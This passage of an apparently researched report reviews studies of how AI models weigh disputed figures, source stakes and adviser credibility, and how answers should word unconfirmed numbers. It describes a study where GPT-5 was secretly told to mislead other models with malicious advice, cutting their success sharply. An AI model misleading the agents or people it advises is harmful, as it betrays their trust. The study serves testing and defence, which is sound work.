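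Expertise also affects how people respond to precise figures. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* reports five experiments on negotiations over houses, jewellery, cars and jobs, with 1,320 experts and amateurs. The more exact an opening offer was, the more it swayed amateurs. Experts resisted offers that were too exact, which they took as a sign of incompetence, unless the other side gave a rationale that made it seem competent. But precision can put off ordinary readers too. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* found that people believed a calculator's estimates less when they had more decimal places.

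### One analyst against three other sources

In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Amazon researchers Pradhan and Goley tested how AI models respond to such cues when they combine several sources. They wrote three workplace chats in which four sources disagree about a number and someone asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. One chat, set at a venture-capital firm, is about the share of a start-up's customers who stay with it. In one version, a senior partner says 85%, a bank 82% and another company 80%, while the firm's own analyst says 49%. The other two chats are about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county.

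The researchers rewrote the analyst's message in six ways. These are the venture-capital versions for an analyst who estimates 75%:

| Presentation | What the analyst adds to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | A mention of "my churn model" |
| Sensible method | 18 months of sales records on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for comparing several customer segments |
| Sensible method, valid statistics | The same, plus a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% |
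| Sensible method, impossible statistics | The same, but with an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
| Mismatched jargon | Technical terms from a procedure that doesn't suit the task |
| Mismatched jargon with a statistic | The same, plus a measure of how well the model fits |

The study also varied which sources agreed, whether the first speaker sounded senior, and whether sources disclosed a conflict of interest, which made little difference. That produced 2,304 versions of each chat, and each model answered every version 20 times. The six main models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two models with public weights, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. The whole study included more than a million trials.

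Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's pull with a Source Preference Index (SPI):

> SPI = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

The index is 0 if the model's answer matches the other sources' average and 1 if it matches the analyst's number. In the version where the analyst says 49%, the three other sources average 82.3%. In one such trial, Sonnet called the analyst's confidence interval suspicious in its reasoning, but then settled on an answer of 52% to 55%. An answer of 55% gives an index of (55 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3) = 0.82, and 52% gives 0.91, so anywhere in that range is more than four-fifths of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's number.

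### Statistics that cannot be right

Sonnet's suspicion was correct. A confidence interval shows how far an estimate could be off because of chance in the sample, and for a share its width depends mainly on the sample size. With 2,400 accounts and an estimate of 75%, the calculation is:

> standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points
>
> 95% interval = 75 ± 1.96 × 0.88 = 73.3% to 76.7%

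The interval should be about 3.5 points wide. The impossible one is 0.06 points wide, which is 58 times too narrow and would require about 8 million accounts. (The valid interval in the experiment, 72% to 78%, is wider than this formula gives, probably because of the correction for several customer segments.)

The flaws in the other two chats are harder to spot and less clear-cut. In the advertising chat, the analyst compares 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003, meaning that chance would almost never produce such a strong result. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the actual split with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the analyst doesn't say they used that test, and other tests have no such limit.

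In the health chat, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between sewage measurements and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley estimate a maximum of about 0.75, given how noisy both measurements are, but they also cite published correlations of up to 0.87. So 0.97 is implausible but not impossible, unlike the venture-capital interval, which is impossible.

### How far the analyst moved the models

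When the analyst was the only dissenter, a bare claim had little effect. Averaging the published results for the six models gives an index of about 0.11 for a bare claim, 0.56 for a sensible method with valid statistics and 0.51 for the same method with impossible statistics.

Much of that increase is reasonable, since an analyst with records on 2,400 accounts deserves more weight than one who offers only a number. To isolate the effect of the statistics, Pradhan and Goley compared each version with the one that described the method but gave no statistics. Valid statistics increased the analyst's influence, and impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. Given the averages above, this implies that the index was roughly 0.39 with the description alone. Impossible statistics are not evidence of careful work, so adding them should have left the index at 0.39 or lowered it.

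However, the 74% is an average over three quite different chats. An appendix breaks the results down by chat with another measure, the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, where 25% would be equal weighting. The venture-capital results are much more favourable to the stronger models:

| Model | Method only | Method, impossible statistics | Method, valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
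| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 44% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 46% | 62% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 51% | 65% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 43% | 48% |
| Qwen3 | 33% | 40% | 44% |

Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost no extra credit for the impossible interval, which is close to what a careful reader would do. The other three models gave it more than half the credit they gave a valid one. In the advertising and health chats, all six models gave the analyst at least as much weight when the statistics were flawed as when they were valid. These shares include trials in which other sources sided with the analyst, so they aren't directly comparable with the 74%, but they suggest that models are most vulnerable when seeing the flaw takes specialist knowledge.

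An exact number might also distort an estimate without making its source seem trustworthy. To rule this out, Pradhan and Goley asked the models to name the most credible source without estimating anything. Across the three chats, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for a bare claim. Opus again did better on venture capital, choosing the analyst 94% of the time when the message described only a method and 52% when it included the impossible interval.

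Mismatched jargon barely changed the models' estimates. However, the jargon versions also left out real information, such as the 18 months of records, which makes this result harder to interpret. OLMo was a partial exception. Its numerical estimates hardly changed, but it named the analyst who used jargon as most credible in 78% of trials, compared with 9% for a bare claim.

### Noticing the flaw and trusting the source anyway

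The models could find some of these flaws when that was their only task. Pradhan and Goley showed each model only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review. All six identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of trials. Opus worked out the correct range of 73.3% to 76.7%. Five of the six identified the health correlation as too high in 75% to 97% of trials, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. No model found the advertising flaw in more than 23% of trials.

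The health chat is the strongest evidence for the researchers' main claim, that models can detect bad statistics but don't use this ability when combining sources. Most models objected to the correlation of 0.97 in a review, yet gave it more weight than the valid 0.71 in the full chat. Some doubt remains because all six models also criticised every valid message they reviewed. The researchers counted a detection only if the model named the specific flaw, but the published rates don't show how often models would have made the same complaint about the 0.71.

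The researchers could read the reasoning that five of the models produced before answering. In the venture-capital chat, these models questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials. Even when they questioned it, they still endorsed the analyst between about half and three-quarters of the time. In the other two chats, they questioned the statistics in at most 6% of trials. These rates are rough because a second AI model classified the reasoning, and it agreed only moderately with a human about what counted as questioning.

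Endorsing a source after questioning one of its statistics can be reasonable. The interval could be a typing error in otherwise sound work, and the analyst might still have the best data. Some of the models' reasoning is harder to defend. In one trial, Opus noted that the 0.97 correlation might reflect overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its own data too closely to predict new data well, and then listed the same correlation among the analyst's strengths. In another, OLMo suspected that the analyst had manipulated the analysis to get an impressive result, then answered 75%, the same number the analyst gave.

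Turning off step-by-step reasoning made little difference in the four models that allow it. Pradhan and Goley write that the index for impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of the index for valid ones with reasoning on or off, but their baseline figures show a gap of 0.08 for Sonnet.

### Instructions to be more careful

The researchers tested whether it helps to tell models to check their sources, adding three instructions one at a time. A generic instruction told models to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically. A statistical one told them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that weren't. A checklist named specific checks, such as whether the claimed precision fits the sample size and whether a correlation is higher than the measurements allow, and told models to give less weight to sources that failed.

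The generic instruction had almost no effect on how the models treated impossible statistics. The statistical instruction often made them more sceptical of all statistics, including valid ones. Sonnet's index fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones, so Sonnet got no better at telling them apart. With the same instruction, Opus came much closer to doubting only the impossible statistics, as its index fell by 0.24 for those and only 0.05 for valid ones.

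The checklist had the largest effects. The gap in the last column is the index for valid statistics minus the index for impossible ones, so a larger gap means better discernment:

| Model | Index, impossible statistics | Index, valid statistics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |
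| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that even the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because the models that clearly lost trust in the impossible statistics also lost trust in the valid ones. That is true of Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, and Sonnet's index for a sound analysis fell by two-fifths. But the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.04 to 0.18 on average, so the checklist also improved their ability to tell good statistics from bad. GPT-5.4 improved while losing little trust in valid statistics. OLMo and Qwen3 became more trusting of both kinds, which is a different failure from scepticism.

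These models are probably sceptical because they find fault with whatever they review. Telling them to look for errors gives them more reasons to doubt every source, and a model that doesn't do the calculation can't tell which reasons are serious. The valid messages also contained things a careful checker could question. For example, the health analyst's valid correlation of 0.71 falls within the researchers' range of 0.62 to 0.75 for the ceiling, so a model could reasonably have marked it down.

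The researchers describe the checklist as unrealistic because its writer must know which flaws to expect. This seems too pessimistic for policy work, since the checklist doesn't include the particular numbers in the chats, and comparing precision with sample size is routine. The harder problem is that a policy estimate can fail in more ways than a short checklist would cover.

### Inside two of the models

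Pradhan and Goley also looked for the cause inside Qwen3 and OLMo. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell a sensible method from mismatched jargon, and tested it on a chat about a different subject. Given one example of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 83% of the time in Qwen3 and 92% in OLMo, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained to tell valid statistics from impossible ones scored only 52% and 56%. These models seem to have a general internal signal for text that reads like proper analysis, but no comparable signal for numbers that are consistent with each other.

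A second test showed that the analyst's description affects the model's estimate. The researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of the description, then restored it one layer at a time and tracked how the estimate recovered. Valid and impossible statistics produced nearly identical patterns, and in Qwen3 no component moved the estimate back when the statistics were impossible. The description mattered most when no other source agreed with the analyst and hardly at all when most did.

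The researchers also argue that a signal for invalid numbers exists when a model reads the message alone, and that the model suppresses it when other sources are present. The evidence for this is weaker. Probes trained on the venture-capital or advertising messages usually ranked the health messages backwards, and the averages look high only because the researchers counted a consistently backwards ranking as a success. The probes may have picked up something simpler, such as the long strings of digits in the impossible venture-capital and advertising messages. The information also didn't always disappear in the full chat. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested only on the venture-capital chat separated valid from impossible statistics almost perfectly.

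Most of this analysis covers Qwen3, the model the analyst influenced least, and it skips the reasoning step. The analysis can't explain why Opus and Sonnet handled the impossible interval better.

### Policy figures and newer models

None of the chats was a policy debate, and the analyst was a colleague, whereas most policy figures come from organisations. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models prefer information from institutions such as governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. A technical report from a government department might therefore sway a model more than a colleague's message, but neither study tested technical writing from an institution.

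The flaws in the experiment are also unusual for policy figures, few of which come with a confidence interval. The estimate of 40,000 lost jobs in Colorado, for instance, is consistent with the study's other numbers, but it depends on a weak assumption that costs rise by 1%. Rinehart's ten-year cost for California's risk assessments is a closer parallel, because it is about nine times the total of the yearly costs in the same article. A model told to redo the sums in that article would probably find the discrepancy, but Pradhan and Goley's results give reason to doubt that it would do so unprompted while combining the article with three other reports.

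One possible remedy is for a model to redo the key calculation for each source separately and write down the result before combining the sources. Asking for a recalculated number would be better than asking for a verdict, since these models criticise everything when asked for criticism. Cunningham and colleagues reduced a different bias in a similar way, by having models summarise each parliamentary speech before merging the summaries. The remedy remains untested on fabricated statistics.

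All six models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from late 2026. Related studies have mixed results. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) had six somewhat older models rate meaningless statements from either a physicist or a spiritual leader. Adding words like "entropy" and "decoherence" to the statements raised the physicist's credibility by at most 0.89 points on a seven-point scale and lowered the spiritual leader's by 0.40 to 4.60 points. Technical vocabulary alone was therefore not very persuasive, which fits the weak effect of mismatched jargon. However, Guan used only two statements of each kind.

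*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found a more basic failure to use a number. Its prompts suggested an answer to a multiple-choice question and stated how often the source of the suggestion was right. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, and a model should move away from the suggestion of a source that is never right. The two models tested, Gemma and Qwen, moved substantially towards the suggestion whether the stated reliability was 25% or 0%. They also moved more when it was 1% than when it was 5%.

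Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) had somewhat more success with prompting in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models for a number, told them what answer a named news site had given, and measured how far the models changed their own answers. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was only 0.03. Asking the models to rate the site first raised it to 0.09, which is still very low. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards claims that were closer to the truth than their own first answers, but no better at favouring reliable sites. Checking a confidence interval depends more on reasoning than on knowing a source's reputation, so newer models may well handle the venture-capital chat better than the six models tested on it. There is less reason to expect progress on flaws like the one in the advertising chat, which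 the models rarely found even when they had only one message to review.

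## Do models discount claims from interested speakers?

AI models discount claims from interested speakers when the prompt plainly states the speaker's stake and contains little other information. The discount is much harder to find in longer, messier text, partly because the models overlook stakes and partly because the experiments on such text are poor at detecting a discount.

### Advice and overheard answers

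People have good reason to trust an overheard remark more than the same remark in a sales pitch. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make this distinction. Two copies of GPT-4o, or two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played a game in which each had to work out the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. Player 2, who had the harder pictures, made a guess and then saw a number from Player 1. The prompt described that number either as Player 1's advice or as Player 1's actual answer, which Player 2 had "spied".

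Like people, both models shifted their answers less towards advice than towards spied answers. They also shifted more when the players shared rewards than when the players competed. Even these 2024 models therefore took some account of a speaker's motives.

When the models reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60% of the way towards Player 1's number in three of four cases. People moved 34% of the way when the number was given as advice and 37% when they spied on it. The researchers suggest that reasoning can increase misplaced trust. But relying heavily on Player 1 may have been sensible, because the models' first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time, compared with 55% for people in the original game.

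### Recommendations with a stated payment

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave models the task that Oktar and colleagues had given people, in which someone recommends a product and may earn a bonus for it. The models rated the recommended option in scenarios about finance, property and medicine, with 16 combinations of four speakers and four payments. In separate conversations, they rated how trustworthy each speaker was and how attractive each payment was. The researchers put these ratings into Oktar's equations and checked how well the predictions matched the models' ratings of the option.

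The match was close for four large models that answered without extended reasoning, with correlations from 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.91 for GPT-4o. Correlations for three small open models were lower, from 0.29 to 0.61. Two reasoning models fell in between, o3-mini at 0.72 and o1 at 0.71, but a third, DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of only 0.33, within the small models' range.

The results for the reasoning models are weak evidence that reasoning makes models less vigilant. Wu and colleagues limited these models to 750 tokens of output, which may have cut off their reasoning, and ran them 10 times per condition instead of the usual 40. DeepSeek-R1's average also combines two very different correlations, 0.79 when someone recommended the product to the model itself and −0.14 when someone recommended it to a user the model was advising. A chatbot answering policy questions is in the adviser's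 position, so this comparison is worth repeating with current models and no token limit.

A high correlation doesn't show that a model discounts by the right amount. Suppose the equations predict ratings of 80, 60, 40 and 20 as the payment grows, and a model gives 80, 79, 78 and 77. The correlation is 1, although the model has barely discounted the best-paid speaker. The predictions also depend on the model's own trust ratings, so a model can score well even if those ratings are too high for every speaker.

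### Sponsored videos

The third experiment used 300 sponsorship segments from YouTube videos. Wu and colleagues removed the brand names and gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B the transcript, the video's title and channel details. The models rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the equations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19 and averaged 0.06.

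Results improved after the addition of one sentence to the prompt instructing the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The correlation rose in all 12 combinations, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. The average reached 0.18. The highest correlation was 0.31, still far below those for the simple recommendations.

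Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra text distracts models from the speaker's motives. As evidence, they found that the equations fitted the shortest quarter of transcripts better than the longest quarter in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the other two, both correlations were zero to 15 decimal places, probably because the fitted equations predicted the same rating for every video.

However, the drop from about 0.9 to below 0.2 exaggerates how much vigilance the models lost. In the earlier experiment, all 16 speakers recommended the same option, so only their motives could explain different ratings. The videos promoted different products, and a model might reasonably have preferred the ones with better features, which would have lowered the correlation because the equations ignore features. The stakes also varied less, because a sponsor was paying every channel. If a model sensibly took 20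 points off every sponsored product, that vigilance would not show up in the correlation, which stays the same when every rating falls by the same amount.

The low correlations show that differences in motive explained little of the models' ratings, but not that the models believed the adverts. Nobody measured how good the products were, so it is unclear whether the extra sentence made the ratings more accurate or only more dependent on motive.

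### Disclosures that were hard to recognise

Pradhan and Goley also tested conflicts of interest in the workplace chats they used to study technical language. In half the versions, a given source's message included a sentence disclosing one. Disclosure moved the models' reliance on the analyst by only +0.018 overall, on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means adopting the analyst's number. In chats where the analyst disagreed with everyone else, disclosure moved reliance by 0.056, while describing a sound method with valid statistics moved it by 0.445, about eight times as much.

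This looks like strong evidence that models ignore stakes until one reads the disclosures:

| Source | Added information | What a reader would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising agency reporting a good return | It wants to double its fee because of the results | It would earn money if believed |
| Company reporting that a start-up keeps its customers | It "came in on the B" | It invested in the start-up, if the reader knows the jargon |
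| Health analyst reporting few infections | The analyst presented the same model at a conference | A credential |
| Health analyst reporting many infections | The same model predicted the spring surge two weeks before the state noticed | A sign of accuracy |
| State surveillance network reporting few infections | It missed the first wave by two weeks | A sign of inaccuracy, but no stake |

Only two of the 18 disclosures, the ones about the advertising agency, clearly show that the source hopes to sell something to the people in the chat. A model that trusted the health analyst more after learning about the spring surge would have been reasoning well.

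The average is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whose disclosures the +0.018 covers. A model that discounts conflicted sources should rely less on the analyst when the analyst has the conflict, and more when another source has it. Suppose the average covers all three sources that could disclose a conflict, and a model's reliance on the analyst falls by 0.05 when the analyst discloses one and rises by 0.05 when either of the others does. The average would be (−0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 = +0.017, close to the published figure. The result is therefore compatible both with models that ignore conflicts and with models that modestly discount conflicted sources. The experiment is good evidence that presentation matters a great deal, but poor evidence on whether models take a source's stake into account.

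### Trusted institutions and repeated claims

Models may also judge a speaker by what kind of source it is, whether or not it has a stake. Schuster and colleagues measured models' preference for institutions by showing them two contradictory tables about an invented person, place or product, and recording how the probability of each answer changed when the tables were attributed to invented sources. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

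This ranking is a reasonable default for simple facts, such as a person's date of birth, which a civil registry has no reason to falsify. It is less suitable for disputed forecasts, since the local officials who underestimated the cost of their own rail projects were also government sources. None of the sources in the experiment had anything to gain, so the experiment can't show whether a government agency would rank lower if it had a stake.

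Repetition overturned the ranking. When the prompt showed a government agency's table once and a social media user's table twice, all the models came to favour the user's version, and the preference moved by 30 percentage points on average. Showing matching tables from two different users moved it by 34 points, but naming both users above a single table moved it by only 6. The models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people who supported the claim.

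Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. This matters for policy because an interested party's figure often appears in many articles that share one origin, as the figure of 40,000 lost jobs in Colorado did. But the models in this experiment are now old and had to choose an answer without reasoning. A model that could trace the articles to their common source might do better.

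### Hints from sources that know nothing

Experiments on a speaker's accuracy have an advantage over those on stakes, because the right discount can be calculated. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* provides such a benchmark for multiple-choice questions with four options. Suppose a predictor names the correct option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It will name a particular option with probability r if that option is correct and (1 − r)/3 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

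> r ÷ [(1 − r)/3] = 3r / (1 − r)

The ratio is 1 for a predictor that is right 25% of the time and lower for worse ones. The experiment measured changes in log-odds, and converting the average changes into likelihood ratios shows how the two models treated the predictor:

| Stated accuracy | Correct ratio | Gemma's ratio | Qwen's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
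| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54 |

Gemma nearly ignored the stated accuracy. Qwen gave close to the right weight to hints from the best predictor but far too much to hints from the poor ones. If Qwen started with a 50% probability for an option, a hint from a predictor no better than chance would typically raise that to 94%.

The models responded more sensibly to motives described in words. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the ratio was about 1.5 for both models, compared with 8 for Gemma and 11 for Qwen when it came from the user's dog. The 1.5 is still too high, because a malicious actor who knows the answer would never suggest it. Stating that the predictor was always wrong reduced trust much less, leaving the ratio at 5.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen.

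These models had only about two billion parameters, and larger models seem to handle accuracy better. In a separate experiment, Guan showed six larger models the records of two villagers who forecast a river's level. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10 of 20. All six models gave more credence to new forecasts from the better forecaster, by 15 to 41 points out of 100. At face value, the records of 90% and 50% imply a gap of about 40 points, so some of the models were close to right. But a list of past results may be easier to use than a stated percentage, and neither experiment involved a forecaster with something to gain.

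### Advisers who want the model to fail

The experiments so far measured ratings and estimates. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) instead measured what happens when models act on advice. They gave six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks of three types: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best online listing while avoiding a scam, and picking the code change that fixes a security flaw. GPT-5 had the right answers and sent suggestions, under secret instructions either to help or to mislead. The six models were told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

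Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Good advice raised the success rate to 91%, while bad advice lowered it to about 31%, 41 percentage points below the rate without advice. Bad advice reduced success most in web browsing (50 points) and least in code (26 points). Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

The models could often tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave the recommended action an average value of 0.54 when the adviser was helpful and −0.47 when it was malicious. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models fail because they trust the adviser naively and don't evaluate the advice unless asked. Pradhan and Goley similarly found that models that could spot an impossible statistic in a review still relied on it in a group chat.

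Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that the advice might be helpful or manipulative and that the model should follow it only if it seemed correct. The other was a Bayesian procedure that uses three separate queries, so that the adviser's arguments can't influence the model's judgement:

1. The model reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. Without seeing the advice, the model gives that action a value v between −1 and 1.
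3. Also without seeing the advice, the model chooses its own action.

The procedure keeps an estimate λ of how useful the adviser is, starting at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability of seeing such a value if the adviser is helpful, and the remainder as the probability if the adviser is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives a new probability P that the adviser is helpful, and λ moves part of the way towards it:

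> new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ)

If the model and the adviser choose differently, the procedure follows the one with more weight. The adviser's weight is λ, and the model's is its estimated success rate without advice.

Adding the average changes to the original success rates gives these approximate results:

| Method | Success with bad advice | Success with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 31% | 91% |
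| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Bayesian procedure | 67% | 74% |
| Ignoring the adviser | 71% | 71% |

The Bayesian procedure recovered about nine-tenths of the loss from bad advice, twice as much as the warning did. On average, it kept only about 3 of the 20 points gained from good advice, which doesn't support Robinson and colleagues' claim that it largely keeps the benefits of good advice. If good and bad advice were equally common, ignoring the adviser would work about as well as the procedure.

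This follows from the formula. In a task with a single decision, P equals (1 + v)/2, so even a perfect value of 1 raises λ only to 0.75. A model that succeeds 70% of the time alone would follow the adviser only if it valued the recommended action above 0.89. At 0.54, the average for good advice, λ is only 0.57 and the model keeps its own choice. The procedure is therefore close to blanket scepticism, although the models' separate ratings contained enough information to do better. A lower threshold might keep more of the good advice, at the risk of letting in more of the bad.

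The warning improved success under bad advice by 28 points in web browsing and 25 in shopping, but by less than 1 point in the coding tasks. Knowing that an adviser might be lying doesn't help a model much if it can't see what is wrong with the advice. Similarly, knowing that a lobby is biased wouldn't help much if the model couldn't assess the lobby's cost estimate.

### Charitable guesses about motives

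A prompt about a policy debate rarely describes a speaker's motives, so a model has to infer them. Two studies of whistleblowing suggest that models judge motives more charitably than people do. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared how five models and two groups totaling 867 people judged a physician who discovered fraudulent billing and either stayed silent or reported it. The models' moral verdicts broadly matched people's. But on a six-point scale, the models rated self-interest 0.91 points lower than people did, hostility 1.07 points lower, and the desire to help others 1.13 points higher.

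Newer models show the same tendency. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) tested Gemma 4 and four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All of them attributed less self-interest to a physician who reported the fraud than people did, though the difference was as small as 0.10 points for some Claude models.

A model might suspect bad motives but have learned in training not to mention them. To check for this, Wu and Shi used probes to read Gemma's internal activity just before it answered. The internal signals for self-interest and intent to harm were about as weak as the ratings, so Gemma did not seem to be hiding any suspicion. But the self-interest probe may be unreliable. When the researchers added that the physician was competing with the accused colleague for a position, Gemma's rating of self-interest rose clearly, while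 the internal signal barely changed.

Gemma often named bad motives once the text gave a reason for them. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8% to 16% of people's explanations mentioned wanting to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. After the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of Gemma's explanations mentioned such a motive.

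The characters are fictional and have no real motives, so people's answers can't be treated as correct, and people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers. How charitably the models explain a character's behaviour also depends on what the character does. When the employee stayed silent, every one of Gemma's explanations mentioned self-interest, compared with 81% of people's. Neither study tested whether this pattern carries over to policy, but if it does, models might suspect a company defending its profits but overlook the stake of a campaigner, an official or an AI company that claims to be protecting the public.

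### From simple tests to policy debates

Models discounted claims most clearly when the prompt supplied the motive, as with the referral payments and the malicious actor. Gemma's explanations changed when the story mentioned a grudge, and the extra sentence about incentives made ratings of sponsored products depend more on motive. This suggests that models can often discount claims but don't account for a speaker's stake unless something in the text prompts them to. In cluttered text, they must identify the stake, infer which way it biases the claim, and still use that information when combining the claim with other evidence.

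The experiments also use different measures. A correlation can be high even when the discount is tiny, and near zero when a model applies the same sensible discount to every speaker. A change in success rate depends on both whether the model can judge the advice and whether it trusts the adviser. These measures can't be put on a single scale, so the correlation of 0.9 for simple recommendations doesn't contradict the 41-point drop in success rate from bad advice.

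A policy debate would test abilities that these experiments left out. Most of the experiments used invented or generic speakers, so they give little indication of whether models apply what they already know about real organisations. For example, a user might paste in CCIA's estimate that federal preemption would save $600 billion, with no mention that CCIA represents large technology companies. A chatbot might know this from its training data. Some of Pradhan and Goley's chats included sources with opposite stakes, such as an investor in the start-up and a bank promoting another company, but the researchers published no separate results for these chats.

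None of the experiments tested a statement against the speaker's interest, such as a trade group's report that compliance would be cheap. In the recommendation experiment, speakers earned bonuses only for recommending the product, so a model could do well by trusting people less the more they were paid. A model that applied the same rule to the trade group would discount the low cost estimate, which is the group's most credible figure because it goes against the group's interest.

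## How should an answer report a figure it cannot confirm?

People who read a chatbot's answer usually can't see which documents the model used or how much it trusted each one, so they have to judge how far to rely on a figure from the wording alone. Many will not check further. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The sentence that gives a disputed number therefore has to include the essential information about it.

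### Five things to include

A reader needs to know who gives the figure, what kind of number it is, which assumption it rests on, what relevant stake the speaker has, and what anyone knows independently. For the forecast of lost jobs in Colorado, that takes about 70 words:

> The Common Sense Institute, a think tank that promotes free enterprise, estimated in 2025 that Colorado's 2024 AI law would leave the state with about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. The figure comes from an economic model that assumes the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries. The researchers chose the 1% themselves. Nobody measured the real cost, and Colorado replaced the law before it took effect.

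When space is short, the stake can go first. It tells the reader only which way an error would probably lean, while the assumption lets them judge the number itself. The independent evidence can shrink to a few words:

> The Common Sense Institute estimated that Colorado would lose about 40,000 jobs if the law raised production costs by 1% in six industries. That increase is an untested assumption.

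A table cell might have room only for "40,000 fewer jobs if costs rise 1% (think tank estimate)". If the condition won't fit, the answer should replace the number with a vaguer statement that won't mislead anyone, such as "one think tank predicted large job losses, but nobody has measured the costs".

The order changes when the speaker has not published the calculation behind a figure. The delivery company that predicts a 12% rise in its costs gives no assumption to report, so its stake matters more and comes first. An answer could say, "The company, which opposes the rule, says its costs would rise by 12% but has not published its accounts."

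Shortening an answer doesn't make it more careful. The ODI, a British institute that studies the use of data, tested models on questions about public services. It found that when it gave the models examples to follow, their answers were shorter and less accurate.

### The Colorado figure in four versions

| Version | Wording | What a reader would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | "Colorado's AI law would have cost the state 40,000 jobs." | Someone has established the number, and people can only disagree about whether the law was worth it. |
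| Bare attribution | "According to the Common Sense Institute, Colorado's AI law would have cost the state 40,000 jobs." | An organisation studied the law and found this. |
| Attribution with the assumption | "The Common Sense Institute estimated that the law would cost 40,000 jobs if it raised production costs by 1% in six industries." | The loss depends on the 1%, so smaller costs would mean fewer lost jobs. |
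| Dismissive | "A pro-business think tank claimed, without evidence, that the law would cost 40,000 jobs." | The figure is false, and the law would have cost few jobs or none. |

Bare attribution is accurate, and it helps readers who know the institute. Others can't tell whether the institute counted something, surveyed employers or picked an assumption. Crenshaw and Richards used bare attribution for the US Chamber of Commerce, and added that the law would cost $7 billion in economic output. A reader could take the jobs and output figures as separate findings, although both probably come from the same 1% scenario.

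The dismissive version is wrong to say "without evidence", because the institute published its model and its assumption. It also encourages readers to believe that the law would have been cheap, which nobody has shown either.

The third version is the best of the four, but 1% sounds tiny. As the comparison with employers' human resources budgets showed, it amounts to roughly $2,700 per worker a year. An answer with room for one more clause should give the assumption as a cost per worker, which most people can judge better than a percentage of production costs.

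### When the user wants one number

Some users will read all this and reply that they just want a number. If the model has a basis for one, it should give it:

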